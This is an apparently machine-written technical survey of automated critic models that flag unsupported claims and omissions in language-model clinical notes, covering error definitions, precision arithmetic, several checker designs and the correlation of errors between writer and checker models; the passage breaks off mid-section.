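# Automated critic models that flag errors in clinical language model output

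## Errors in model-written clinical text and the measures of a checker

Clinicians use language models to draft visit notes, discharge summaries and replies to patients' messages. The writer model, which produces the draft, may work from a visit transcript, earlier notes in the patient's record or a clinical guideline. An ambient scribe is a product that listens to a consultation and drafts the note. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 30% of physicians reported using AI for discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes, 28% for chart summaries and 19% for draft replies to patients. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, reported that 27 scribes were in use in England and that none had medical device status.

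The usual safeguard is a clinician who reads, corrects and signs the draft. Some services also run the finished draft through a checker, an automated system that flags suspected errors, before the clinician sees it. A critic model is a checker that is itself a language model and describes each suspected error in words, for example that the draft gives a dose nobody mentioned. Research on scalable oversight develops ways for people to supervise AI work they could not reliably judge unaided, and it studies critic models as one such aid.

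### Unsupported claims and omissions

The source is the material a draft should be based on, such as the transcript or the record. A claim is a statement in the draft that a reader can check on its own, and one sentence often contains several. A claim is unsupported if the source contradicts it or does not contain it, and most papers call such a claim a hallucination. An omission is a fact that the source establishes and the draft should include but does not.

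In an invented consultation, a 61-year-old man sees his general practitioner about his left knee, which has hurt for two weeks. He takes ibuprofen when the pain is bad. He mentions that penicillin once gave him a rash, and that the knee kept him from dancing at his daughter's wedding. The doctor finds slight swelling, refers him to physiotherapy and asks to see him again in six weeks. The writer model drafts this note: "Right knee pain for two weeks. Takes ibuprofen 400 mg as needed. Slight swelling on examination. Refer to physiotherapy, review in six weeks."

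The transcript supports the duration of the pain but contradicts "right knee." The 400 mg dose is unsupported but not contradicted, because nobody mentioned a dose. The missing penicillin reaction is an omission. The wedding is also missing, but a note about a knee doesn't need to mention it.

*MAM-AI* (2026) describes a system that answers questions from nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, and it uses similar categories for text written from guidelines. It counts contradictions and unsupported additions as failures of faithfulness to the guideline, but not omissions, because leaving something out does not add invented content. A draft that omits the penicillin reaction can therefore still score well on faithfulness by this definition.

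A checker needs explicit rules for borderline cases of "supported". If the draft had said "osteoarthritis of the knee", many doctors would consider that a reasonable inference for a man of 61. Under the written instructions in *Verification Turns Capability Gaps into Routing Decisions* (2026), however, the checker must reject any diagnosis absent from the dialogue, however plausible. It must accept "elevated BP" when the dialogue contains a high blood pressure reading, and always accept placeholders such as "Not documented". *CARE* (2026), which describes a safety layer for medical summaries, adds a middle grade for claims that are supported at their core but imprecise or incomplete in detail.

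Omissions are difficult to judge because the checker must decide what the note should contain. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) built a test of whether facts from a transcript survive into the note, and acknowledged that a concise note can legitimately leave some of them out. Omissions are also harder for the signing clinician to see. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) points out that a reader can find and delete a wrong statement, but has to notice that a detail is missing and reconstruct it from memory. A doctor who remembers the visit may well catch the error in "right knee", but nothing in the draft would remind her of the missing penicillin.

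### Support and truth

Comparing a draft with its source shows whether the source supports the draft, not whether the draft is true of the patient. If a patient's record lists a latex allergy because someone once typed the entry into the wrong chart, a draft that repeats the allergy is supported by the record but false, and a checker with access only to that record has no basis for objecting. If the doctor notices the patient limping after the recording has stopped, "Walks with a limp" is true, but nothing in the transcript supports it.

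Papers define "hallucination" differently. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) uses the word for information that is not present in the input. *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) defines a medical hallucination as any misleading medical content that a model generates. A false latex allergy copied from the input would count as a hallucination under the second definition but not the first.

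Much of what physicians write in discharge summaries has no visible source in the earlier notes. In *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization*, Dua, Wolff and colleagues (2026) split physicians' summaries of 200 admissions from MIMIC-III, a public database of hospital records, into 33,522 facts. A language model then looked for each fact in the earlier notes from the same admission and found support for only 18.8% of them. It found support for 65.4% and 63.5% of the facts in summaries that two language models had written from those notes.

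The other four-fifths of the physicians' facts may still be correct, because a discharge summary also records decisions made that day, plans for follow-up and things the patient said at the bedside. The method may also understate support, because it did not count clinical plausibility and, when the notes were split into several chunks, required a single chunk to support the whole fact. Even allowing for that, a strict checker given only the earlier notes would flag much of what physicians legitimately include.

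### Severity

A raw error rate gives a missing allergy the same weight as a trivial omission. Asgari and colleagues therefore call an error major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or management, and minor otherwise. In the invented draft, the wrong knee and the penicillin reaction would probably both be major. The 400 mg might be either, depending on who relies on it next. *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation*, an evaluation in a 290-bed Japanese hospital, applied the same two grades and classed 10 of 19 hallucinations as major.

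Severity is hard to grade consistently. When Fox and colleagues had two leading language models rate the importance of the same clinical details without written criteria, the ratings agreed barely more often than chance (Cohen's kappa of 0.177, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Kappa rose to 0.662 with a written rubric of three grades (critical, supporting and peripheral), but the second test used a different pair of models and different details, so the rubric may not account for the whole gain. A clinician from outside the study later applied the rubric blind to 12 findings and gave nine of them the same grade, with the other three one grade off.

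*CARE* rates importance and support on separate scales, so a sentence can be accurate and still not belong in the summary. This separation also matters when evaluating a checker, because one that catches most errors may still miss the few that could hurt someone, and an overall score would not show those misses.

### How often errors occur

Asgari and colleagues conducted what they believed was the largest manual evaluation of model-written clinical notes at the time. They ran 18 experiments, each using GPT-4 to write notes for 25 consultations, and varied the prompt or the sequence of steps. Most of the transcripts came from PriMock57, a public set of mock primary-care consultations in which actors played the patients. Fifty doctors annotated the results. Two reviewers compared each sentence of a note with the transcript, and reviewers also checked the transcript for clinically relevant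 sentences missing from the note. A senior clinician settled disagreements.

Hallucinations appeared in 191 of 12,999 note sentences (1.47%), and the notes omitted 1,712 of 49,590 transcript sentences (3.45%). The doctors rated 84 of the hallucinations (44%) and 286 of the omissions (16.7%) as major. Asgari and colleagues concluded that hallucinations are more likely to lead to harm. That holds for an individual error, but the notes contained more than three major omissions for every major hallucination. Of the hallucinations, 43% were outright fabrications and about 30% were negations of clinically relevant facts. Major hallucinations appeared most often in the plan, the part of a note with instructions for colleagues and patients.

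All the authors worked for Tortus AI, a company that sells an ambient scribe, and the baseline prompts came from its product. The rates are also averages over very different conditions. One experiment, in which the model first broke the transcript into a list of facts, produced 25 major hallucinations in 25 notes, while one of the best prompts produced a single major hallucination. In another experiment, clinicians wrote the notes by hand, and the pooled figures appear to include those notes. GPT-4 is also now an old model. The 1.47% is best read as an order-of-magnitude estimate for carefully prompted notes from short consultations, rather than as the error rate of any current product.

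Error rates in other studies look far worse. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Kornblith, 2025) reported hallucinations in 42% of GPT-4's summaries of 100 emergency visits and omissions in 47%. The average potential for harm was low, however, at 0.57 out of 7. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summarization, cites published hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6%.

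Much of that spread can come from the unit of counting. Asgari and colleagues counted sentences, while Kornblith counted whole summaries, each with many chances for an error. The notes in the Asgari study averaged about 29 sentences. If every sentence independently had a 1.47% chance of a hallucination, the share of notes with at least one would be 1 − (1 − 0.0147)^29, or about 35%. At the same sentence-level rate, the share would be 14% for ten-sentence notes and 59% for sixty-sentence notes. Real errors also cluster, and the same 191 errors affect fewer notes when several fall in one. Converting a sentence-level rate into a note-level rate therefore requires knowing the length of the notes and how the errors are spread across them.

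The two error rates within the Asgari study also can't be compared directly, because they have different denominators. The omission rate (3.45%) is a share of transcript sentences, and its denominator is almost four times as large as that of the hallucination rate (1.47%). Each note has an average of 3.8 omissions and 0.42 hallucinations, a ratio of nine to one, although the ratio of the two rates is only a little over two.

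Even when studies use the same unit, their error rates can differ because their reviewers apply different standards. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) found a verified failure in 31.3% of notes from three commercial scribes, but stressed that the figure depends on their reviewers' rules. *Hardening The Shell*, Tortus' account of its own automated checker, reports that about a third of live notes were free of hallucinations before correction. The earlier study by Tortus employees found 191 sentences with hallucinations in 450 notes, so at least 58% of those notes had none.

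### Detection, false alarms and precision

A checker can fail by missing an error or by flagging something that is correct. The detection rate, also called sensitivity, is the share of texts or claims containing an error that the checker flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of error-free texts or claims that it flags. Precision is the share of flags that point to a real error, so it reflects how often a clinician reviewing the flags will find one.

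Precision depends heavily on how rare errors are. Suppose a hypothetical checker has a detection rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, and it examines 1,000 sentences with hallucinations at the rate Asgari and colleagues found. About 14.7 of the sentences contain an error. Rounded to whole sentences, the result is:

| | Sentence has an error | Sentence is error-free | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
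| Flagged | 12 | 49 | 61 |
| Not flagged | 3 | 936 | 939 |
| Total | 15 | 985 | 1,000 |

Only 12 of the 61 flags are correct, a precision of about 19%. The false alarms outnumber the true ones because 5% of a very large group is more than 80% of a very small one. In general, with p for the share of sentences that contain an error, d for the detection rate and f for the false-alarm rate,

precision = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f).

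Catching every error would raise this checker's precision only to 23%, whereas cutting its false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% would raise it to about 54%. If 44% of the errors are major and the checker catches major and minor ones equally well, about one in twelve of its current flags points to an error that could affect the patient's care.

With a false-alarm rate of 5% per sentence, the clinician would see about 1.4 false flags per 29-sentence note and one true flag every three notes. If false alarms occur independently, about 77% of error-free notes would have at least one false flag. Two checkers with the same quoted false-alarm rate can therefore create very different amounts of work, depending on whether their developers counted sentences or notes.

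Omissions do not fit the table as it stands, because a missing fact has no sentence in the draft to flag. Researchers instead count omissions per fact in the source or per note. Some experiments need no flagging threshold. The checker scores a flawed note and its corrected version, and the researchers record how often the flawed one gets the lower score, counting ties as half. This measure is called paired discrimination, and guessing would give 0.5. It suits laboratory comparisons rather than clinical use, because a clinician with a new draft has no corrected version to compare it with.

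## How automated checkers are built

The simplest checker makes a single call to a critic model. Other designs split the draft into claims, use fixed rules or database queries to compare it with structured data, or sample several answers from a model and measure how much they disagree. A fictional hospital stay illustrates where each design works and fails.

An 84-year-old woman comes into hospital with a bleeding stomach ulcer. The admission note of 6 March records that she takes the blood thinner apixaban, 5 mg twice daily, and that the doctors have stopped it. The ward note of 14 March reads: "No further bleeding. Restart apixaban at 2.5 mg twice daily. Stop if bleeding recurs." The medication table lists 2.5 mg doses from that evening. The writer model then drafts this sentence for the discharge summary: "Apixaban 5 mg twice daily was restarted on 14 March and should be stopped if bleeding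 recurs." The dose is double what the ward doctor ordered, but the rest of the sentence is correct.

### One call to a critic model

A single-call critic receives the source, the draft and a set of instructions in one prompt. It returns a verdict, a score or a list of suspect passages, often in a fixed format so that other software can highlight the passages. For the apixaban sentence, a good critic would quote "5 mg" and point to the ward note. Because the prompt contains the whole record, the critic can work out that the order of 14 March replaced the dose in the admission note. But it may not check every statement, and the record of a long stay may not fit in one prompt.

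What a critic flags depends largely on the standard in its instructions. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) describes a pipeline that asks a model to list any sentences that conflict with current medical literature or may harm a patient, and any missing information that could make the answer harmful. A critic with only those instructions and no patient record would probably not flag the apixaban sentence, because 5 mg twice daily is a standard dose.

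A single score for a whole text can also hide a serious error. In an example from *Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions* (2026), a chatbot presented itself to a user as a licensed mental health professional. The critic gave the response a hallucination score of only 2 and called it "mostly accurate".

In *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Reduce Hallucination in Clinical Tasks?*, Jang, Joshi and Yu (2026) tested single-call critics on 200 discharge summaries, each paired with an account of the hospital stay. The critics had to flag every unsupported passage and explain why, and the researchers compared the flags with passages that medical experts had marked. GPT-5.4-mini reached an F1, the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate, of 0.415. A critic that caught 42% of the marked passages and was right in 42% of its flags would get about the same score.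 The researchers had switched off the models' reasoning modes, which may have lowered the scores.

They also tried arrangements in which several copies of a model answered separately, debated or refined each other's answers before a final copy decided. The best of these raised GPT-5.4-mini's F1 to 0.497. Across four models and three clinical tasks, the rate of unsupported or contradictory statements in the explanations changed clearly in 12 of 36 comparisons. It fell in four, all with GPT-5.4-mini, and rose in eight, spread over the other three models. A separate language model graded the explanations, so this result is less certain than the F1 scores, which are based on the experts' marks.

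### Claim-by-claim checking

A claim-by-claim checker splits the draft into claims, retrieves relevant passages from the source, labels each claim and combines the labels. FActScore popularised this procedure in 2023 for biographies, and VeriFact uses it to check text against patient records. The procedure ensures that the checker considers every claim it has extracted, and it works when the source is too long for one prompt. However, the extra steps add more ways the check can fail.

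A careless split of the apixaban sentence might produce these four claims:

| Claim | Retrieved passage | Label | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apixaban was restarted on 14 March. | Ward note: "Restart apixaban" | Supported | Correct |
| The apixaban dose is 5 mg twice daily. | Admission note: takes 5 mg twice daily | Supported | Missed error |
| Apixaban should be stopped. | Ward note: "Restart apixaban" | Contradicted | False alarm |
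| The bleeding has recurred. | Ward note: "No further bleeding" | Contradicted | False alarm |

The last two claims are false, but they are not in the draft. The splitter created them by dropping the word "if". It also separated the dose from the restart, so the old dose in the admission note appeared to support the claim.

The retrieval step contributed to the missed error. Search tools rank passages by shared words or similarity of meaning, and the admission note matches "apixaban 5 mg twice daily" almost word for word. A checker that retrieved both notes with their dates would be more likely to detect the change. In the labelling step, a language model or a smaller trained classifier classifies the passages as supporting the claim, contradicting it or doing neither.

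A careful split would produce two claims, "Apixaban was restarted on 14 March at 5 mg twice daily" and "Apixaban should be stopped if bleeding recurs". The ward note contradicts the first and supports the second, so the checker flags only the first.

Many systems use the labels to score a draft by the share of its claims that the source supports. Here the careless split (two out of four) and the careful split (one out of two) both score 50%, although only the careful split exposed the wrong dose. A clinician therefore needs to see the individual flags and the passages behind them. Even with a perfect split, the system misses omissions unless it also lists the facts in the source and looks for each in the draft.

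### How much the split matters

Huang, DeLucia and colleagues (2025), in *MedScore*, found false claims of the same kind in real splits. Doctors had answered patients' questions on Reddit, and a language model had expanded their answers. In one split, advice that applied "if the tests are rare or uncommon" became the claim "The tests are rare."

The MedScore paper compared three methods of splitting answers into claims. FActScore produced an average of 28.6 claims per answer, MedScore 13.6 and VeriScore 3.9. In a manual review of three answers, 14 of FActScore's 75 claims were valid, compared with 28 of MedScore's 39 and nine of VeriScore's ten. However, VeriScore extracted no claims from 15% of the answers, and a checker can't flag a claim that was never extracted. The factual-accuracy score for the same answers varied significantly with the splitting method, the reference material and the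 model that labelled the claims.

*FactEHR* (Munnangi, Swaminathan et al., 2024) examined splitting on a much larger scale, using 2,168 clinical notes (procedure notes, nursing notes, progress notes and discharge summaries) from three hospital systems. Four language models split each note into facts. The researchers then built 987,266 entailment pairs, which are pairs of texts used to check whether one logically follows from the other. About half are used to check whether the note supports an extracted fact, which gives the share of facts that are accurate. The rest are used to check whether the full list of facts supports a sentence of the note, which gives the share of the note that the split preserved.

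From the same discharge summaries, o1-mini produced 1.55 facts per sentence and Llama 3 8B produced only 0.60. Accuracy was generally better than completeness. On discharge summaries, 97.0% of GPT-4o's facts followed from the note, but they covered only 79.0% of the note's sentences. Weighting sentences by the number of facts they contained raised the coverage to 86.9%. Experts reviewed lists of facts from 20 notes and judged only one list complete, and a checker using an incomplete list would skip part of the draft without warning.

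GPT-4o labelled all the pairs, including those from its own splits, and seven clinical experts labelled a random 1,036 of them. GPT-4o labelled as supported 96% of the pairs that the experts considered supported, and the experts agreed with 86% of its "supported" labels. It therefore wrongly accepted claims more often than it wrongly rejected them, which is the riskier error for a safety check. The notes came from hospital records rather than model-written drafts, so the study measures splitting and labelling, not how well a complete checker finds a writer model's errors.

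### Rules and database queries

Some checks need little judgement. If the draft gives a dose of 5 mg and the medication table gives 2.5 mg, ordinary software can compare the numbers. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Healthcare LLMs with Granular Fact-Checking and Domain-Specific Adaptation* (Zeba, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2025) describes a checker for discharge summaries built on this principle. It reduces each statement to an entity, an attribute, a value and a time. A sentence saying that apixaban was restarted at 5 mg twice daily on 14 March would yield something like (apixaban, restarted, 5 mg twice daily, 14 March).

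The checker reduces the patient's record to the same form and finds the most similar entry for each statement, using language encoders that turn text into vectors but do not generate any. Fixed rules then compare each pair:

- The numerical rule requires values and units to match, so it would flag 5 mg against 2.5 mg.
- The negation rule flags "no evidence of pneumonia" when the record says "treated for pneumonia".
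- The time rule requires events to appear in the same order as in the record.
- Two further rules look for states that cannot coexist and for consequences that should follow, such as antibiotics after pneumonia.
- A presence rule looks for important record entries with no counterpart in the summary, which makes it a check for omissions.

The rules give the same answer every time, and a reader can see which one failed. But they depend on the matching step. If the software pairs the apixaban sentence with the admission note, the two doses agree and the checker misses the error. Some rules are also too rigid for medicine, since viral pneumonia often needs no antibiotics.

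Zeba and colleagues tested the checker on 3,786 statements from 104 summaries and reported a precision of 0.89, which applies to its "supported" verdicts. Their other figures imply that about 57% of its flags were correct. The checker caught about 656 of 944 unsupported statements (a detection rate of 69%) and wrongly flagged about 502 of 2,842 supported ones (a false-alarm rate of 18%). A quarter of the statements in this test were unsupported. If only 1.5% were, and the detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same, about one flag in 18 would be correct.

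The grading was not fully independent, because the clinician reviewed verdicts the checker had already produced, which can bias the clinician towards agreement. Zeba and colleagues report slightly higher accuracy for their checker than for an earlier system, DOSSIER (79.1% against 78.6%), but the two were tested on different sets of claims.

*DOSSIER* (Zhang, Nagesh and colleagues, 2024) translates a claim into a database query without ever giving the language model the patient's data. Software first tags the medical terms in the claim with standard codes. The model then receives the tagged claim and the column headings of the hospital's tables, and writes an SQL query. The query runs locally on the patient's tables and on a store of general medical relations, such as "nitroprusside is a vasodilator". DOSSIER counts the returned rows to choose between "true", "false" and "not enough information",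 and shows the rows as evidence.

For the apixaban claim, the query might request all 5 mg doses of apixaban given since 14 March. It would return nothing. DOSSIER treats an empty result as "not enough information" rather than "false", so the clinician would have to look up the dose. DOSSIER cannot check the instruction to stop the drug if bleeding recurs, because that instruction exists only in the free text of the ward note.

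Zhang and colleagues tested the system on 4,250 claims, generated from 20 templates, about 100 intensive-care admissions. The correct answers came from hand-written queries rather than a language model. With Claude 2, a 2023 model, accuracy ranged from 68.9% to 84.2% depending on how many tables a claim involved and whether it required general medical knowledge. The correct answer was "not enough information" for half the claims, so always giving that answer would have scored 50%.

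The researchers examined 50 errors and found that 34% arose because the tagging software missed a medical term and 22% because the query's logic was faulty. Accuracy also fell from 79.4% to 73.8% when a model reworded 500 of the claims. Sentences in real discharge summaries vary far more than templates do, so accuracy could be even lower on a writer model's drafts. A current model would probably write better queries, but it would still have no table to check for facts recorded only in notes.

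### Repeated sampling

Another kind of check is to ask a model the same question several times. If the model is guessing, its answers should vary. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced a measure of this variation, semantic entropy, in *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023). Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues developed it into a detector in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024).

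To check the apixaban sentence, the system turns the claim into a question, such as "At what dose was apixaban restarted?", and has the writer model answer it perhaps ten times from the same record. It then groups answers with the same meaning, so that "5 mg twice daily" and "5 mg every 12 hours" fall together. Two answers belong in one group if each implies the other. With x for the question and c for a group of equivalent answers, the semantic entropy is

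SE(x) = −Σ p(c | x) log p(c | x),

where the sum runs over all the groups and p(c | x) is the total probability of the answers in group c. If the model's probabilities are unavailable, the share of sampled answers in each group can stand in for them.

Suppose five of ten answers give 2.5 mg, three give 5 mg and two state that the record does not mention a dose. The shares are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so the entropy is 1.03 using natural logarithms. Ten answers with ten different meanings would give 2.30. The system flags the claim if the entropy exceeds a chosen threshold.

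Now suppose the writer model relies on the admission note every time and all ten answers give 5 mg. The answers form one group with a share of 1, and because log 1 is 0, the entropy is 0. Ten correct answers of 2.5 mg would also give 0, so the measure cannot distinguish an error the model always repeats from a fact it always gets right. Farquhar and colleagues therefore limited their method to arbitrary errors, which change from one sample to the next. Zeba and colleagues similarly object that, in clinical use, such methods rely on agreement between outputs instead of evidence in the source.

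A checker can repeat the same mistake each time it is run, even when it has the source. *CARE* queries GPT-5-mini five times about each summary sentence and averages the answers. In its tests on consultation notes, clinicians identified 19 unsupported sentences that GPT-5, which supplied the reference labels, had accepted. GPT-5-mini also accepted seven of the 19 in all five runs, giving them a perfect support score, so further runs would probably not have helped.

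### Revising the draft after a flag

A checker can pass its flags to a model that rewrites the draft. *AgenticSum* (Piya and Beheshti, 2026) uses such a loop for clinical summaries. It shortens the source to the sentences it ranks as most relevant, writes a draft from them, then flags and revises weakly supported sentences.

The system runs two checks on each sentence and flags it if either one fails. The first check asks a language model whether the full source supports the sentence, and forbids it to rely on medical knowledge or plausible inference. The second uses attention weights, the numbers inside a language model that determine how strongly each new word draws on earlier text. The system calculates what share of this weight fell on the source while the model was writing the sentence, and flags the sentence if the share is low. A low share may mean that the model produced the text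 largely from its own previous words. This check would be less help with the apixaban error, because a model that copied 5 mg from the admission note was drawing on the source.

The revising model receives the flagged sentences and the shortened source, but not the full source. If the shortening removed the ward note of 14 March, the model cannot find the correct dose. The loop stops when the average attention score stabilises, when a round produces no new flags or when it reaches a fixed limit. If the system flags a sentence in one round and fails to repair it, flagging it again in the next round does not count as a new flag, so the loop can end with the error still in the summary.

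Piya and Beheshti reported lower hallucination ratings with the loop than for the other models they tested. On hospital notes, the average was 1.88 on a scale from 1 to 5, where lower is better, compared with 2.11 for Llama 3.2 3B without the loop. A small Llama model gave these ratings, so they are weak evidence. In a survey, 23 people, at most eight of whom had a medical degree, compared original and revised summaries of three notes. Average severity fell from between 3.7 and 4.1 to about 2. This suggests that the loop can repair a bad draft, but the researchers had chosen original drafts that contained hallucinations, so the survey didn't measure how often the loop would make a good draft worse.

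Whether revision helps also depends on the model. Jang and colleagues showed four models the errors flagged in their own explanations and asked them to rewrite the text. Three reduced their errors, but the smallest, Llama 3.2 3B, did not, and it introduced the most new contradictions.

### Separate detectors for unsupported claims and omissions

*CARE* leaves the draft unchanged and highlights sentences for a clinician to review. It marks draft sentences that the source may not support, and separately marks important source sentences that seem to be missing from the draft. It does not split sentences into claims, so it would highlight the whole apixaban sentence rather than just the dose.

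GPT-5-mini grades each draft sentence as supported (1), partly supported (0.5) or unsupported (0). If its five runs on the apixaban sentence returned one "supported", three "partly supported" and one "unsupported", the average would be 0.5. *CARE* flags every sentence whose average is at or below a threshold. It chooses the threshold with conformal risk control, a statistical method that uses labelled examples to limit how often a checker fails on similar documents. In the main tests, the limit for unsupported claims was a 15% chance that a document would contain an unflagged unsupported sentence. With 86 labelled examples for the consultation notes, the method selected the threshold that produced the fewest flags while leaving such a sentence in at most 12 of them.

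The omission detector scores each source sentence for importance and for absence from the draft, and shows the sentence to the clinician only if both scores are high enough. If the ward note also says "Repeat blood count in one week" and the draft never mentions it, that sentence should pass both tests. The system has to set the two thresholds together, because when the researchers set the importance threshold alone and then added an absence test, the average share of omissions the detector missed rose to between 19% and 50%, against a target of 15%.

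The drafts came from Llama 3.3 70B. Results for three of the five tasks were as follows, with GPT-5's labels as the reference:

| Task | Draft sentences flagged per document | Unsupported sentences caught | Source sentences shown per document | Omissions caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation notes | 3.7 (13.7%) | 87.5% | 15.2 (29.3%) | 88.7% |
| Hospital-course summaries | 2.3 (13.5%) | 85.7% | 71.4 (62.0%) | 89.5% |
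| Private discharge summaries | 8.1 (22.6%) | 94.9% | 235.8 (65.7%) | 90.9% |

Between 4% and 9% of the draft sentences in these tasks were unsupported, which implies that roughly one flag in three was correct. With a few flags per document, that workload seems manageable. The omission detector gives clinicians much more to review. For discharge summaries, it caught 91% of omissions by showing the clinician about 236 source sentences, or two-thirds of the record.

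The choice of model affects the workload more than it affects the number of missed errors, because the method adjusts the threshold until it meets the target. On consultation notes, a small open model, Qwen3.5-4B, met the target for unsupported claims only by flagging every sentence. AlignScore, a classifier trained to judge factual consistency, had to flag 66% of sentences.

The 15% limit applies to errors as GPT-5 labels them, and GPT-5 belongs to the same model family as the checker, GPT-5-mini. Two clinicians therefore labelled 46 documents independently. *CARE* flagged 73 of the 83 unsupported sentences in their combined labels, or 88%. This is the strongest evidence for the design, although most of those documents also helped to set the thresholds. GPT-5's own labels were less reliable. On consultation notes, they included only 48% of the sentences the clinicians considered unsupported.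 The clinicians also disagreed about omissions, so the average share that *CARE* missed in consultation notes was 6.7% by one clinician's labels and 21.0% by the other's.

In a small randomised trial, three clinicians completed 75 reviews with or without *CARE*'s highlights. The clinicians found 50.4% of omissions without the highlights. When highlights were shown, 79.0% of omissions were marked by either the clinician or *CARE*, and reviews took no longer. The 79.0% includes every omission *CARE* highlighted, whether or not the clinician acted on it. The share that clinicians marked themselves rose only to 60.3%, which could be chance (p = 0.08). They edited unsupported sentences at similar rates whether or not *CARE* had flagged them.

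## Why a writer and its checker can miss the same errors

A writer model that makes errors at 20% of the difficult points in a record, paired with a checker that misses 20% of errors, would leave undetected errors at 4% of those points if the two models failed independently. The real figure can be several times higher when errors are correlated, meaning that two readers or models share them more often than independent failures would produce. Correlated errors arise because some errors are hard for almost any reader to spot, because models resemble one another, and because the writer and the checker often rely on the same faulty source.

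### The joint-miss formula

Suppose two equally good readers look for errors in the same drafts without conferring. Let t(x) be the probability that a reader misses error x. On any single error the two fail independently, so both miss it with probability t(x)². Averaged over all errors, the share that both miss is

E[t²] = (E[t])² + Var(t),

where E[t] is the share that each reader misses alone. Var(t), the variance of t, measures how much difficulty differs from one error to the next. Multiplying the two miss rates gives only the first term. The variance is zero if every error is equally hard to spot and positive otherwise, so multiplication is nearly always too optimistic.

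In this example, most errors are easy and a minority are hard:

| Errors | Share of all errors | One reader misses | Both readers miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80% | 5% | 0.25% |
| Hard | 20% | 80% | 64% |
| All | 100% | 20% | 13% |

Together, the two readers miss 13% of the errors, whereas multiplying their miss rates would predict 4%. An error that the first reader misses is probably a hard one, so the second reader also misses it 65% of the time. Adding a third reader of the same kind would lower the share that all of them miss only to about 10%, whereas multiplication would predict 0.8%.

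The same arithmetic applies to a writer and a checker if x stands for a point where a draft can go wrong, such as a dose that changed during a hospital stay. Suppose t(x) is both the writer's probability of making a mistake at that point and the checker's probability of missing it. The writer then errs at 20% of the points, and the checker catches only 35% of those errors. If researchers planted errors evenly across all points, the same checker would catch 80% of them.

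For two different readers, with miss probabilities a(x) and b(x), covariance replaces variance:

E[ab] = E[a]E[b] + Cov(a, b).

The covariance is positive if errors that are hard for one reader tend to be hard for the other, and negative if they tend to be easy for the other. Suppose the second reader in the example also finds 20% of errors hard, but none of the ones the first reader finds hard. Each reader still misses 20% of errors, but they both miss the same error only 1.75% of the time, compared with 4% if their misses were independent.

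Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, proved that if two different methods are equally effective when applied twice, using each once leaves fewer errors than using either twice. This may not hold if one method is much weaker. For example, if one reader misses 20% of errors, mostly the same ones on each pass, and a second has a 70% chance of missing any given error, independently of the first, together they miss 14% (0.2 × 0.7). That is slightly more than the first reader would miss in two passes.

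They illustrated the result with data from students who had looked for eight planted faults in each of two railway signalling programs. Twenty-seven students read the code and 36 ran tests. Some faults were much easier to find by one method. In the second program, for example, 15% of the code readers missed one fault, compared with 94% of the testers. The formula predicts these shares of missed faults:

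| | First program | Second program |
|---|---|---|
| Two code readers | 23.5% | 25.3% |
| Two testers | 28.2% | 32.9% |
| One of each | 19.9% | 17.9% |
| One of each, if independent | 19.4% | 21.7% |

The mixed pair does best on both programs, even though the covariance is slightly positive on the first. A different checker can therefore help even if its errors partly overlap with the writer's.

### Independently written programs that failed together

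The theory comes from research on software reliability. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately and a majority vote decides the output, in the hope that the programs will rarely fail together. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, modelled this using the proportion of programmers whose program would fail on each input. They proved that separately written programs fail independently only if that proportion is the same for practically every input. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to teams using different methods and showed that joint failures could, in theory, be rarer than if the programs failed independently.

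Knight and Leveson tested the assumption directly in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. After each program passed 200 acceptance tests, the researchers ran it on a million random test cases and compared its results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

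Each program was very reliable on its own. Six never failed, and the worst succeeded in 99% of the tests. But two or more failed together in 1,255 tests, about ten times the roughly 126 expected from their individual failure rates if they had failed independently. In two tests, eight programs failed.

In the preliminary analysis, every common fault appeared at both universities, so being taught at the same university did not explain the overlap. Four programmers, for instance, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, and rounding then produced wrong answers in borderline cases. About half of all the faults appeared in more than one program. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, or that testing removes unusual faults and leaves the common ones. They thought a flaw in the shared specification was an unlikely cause because an earlier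 experiment had already exposed the specification's problems.

### Measurements on language models

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. When two of the 71 models on the Helm leaderboard were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. For 349 models on a HuggingFace leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. After adjustment for accuracy and other features, this agreement was about 2 percentage points higher on Helm and 7 on HuggingFace for models from the same company. More accurate models also shared more wrong answers, even when they came from different companies.

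Those percentages describe what happens once both models are wrong, not how often they are wrong together. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a broader measure of similarity,

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

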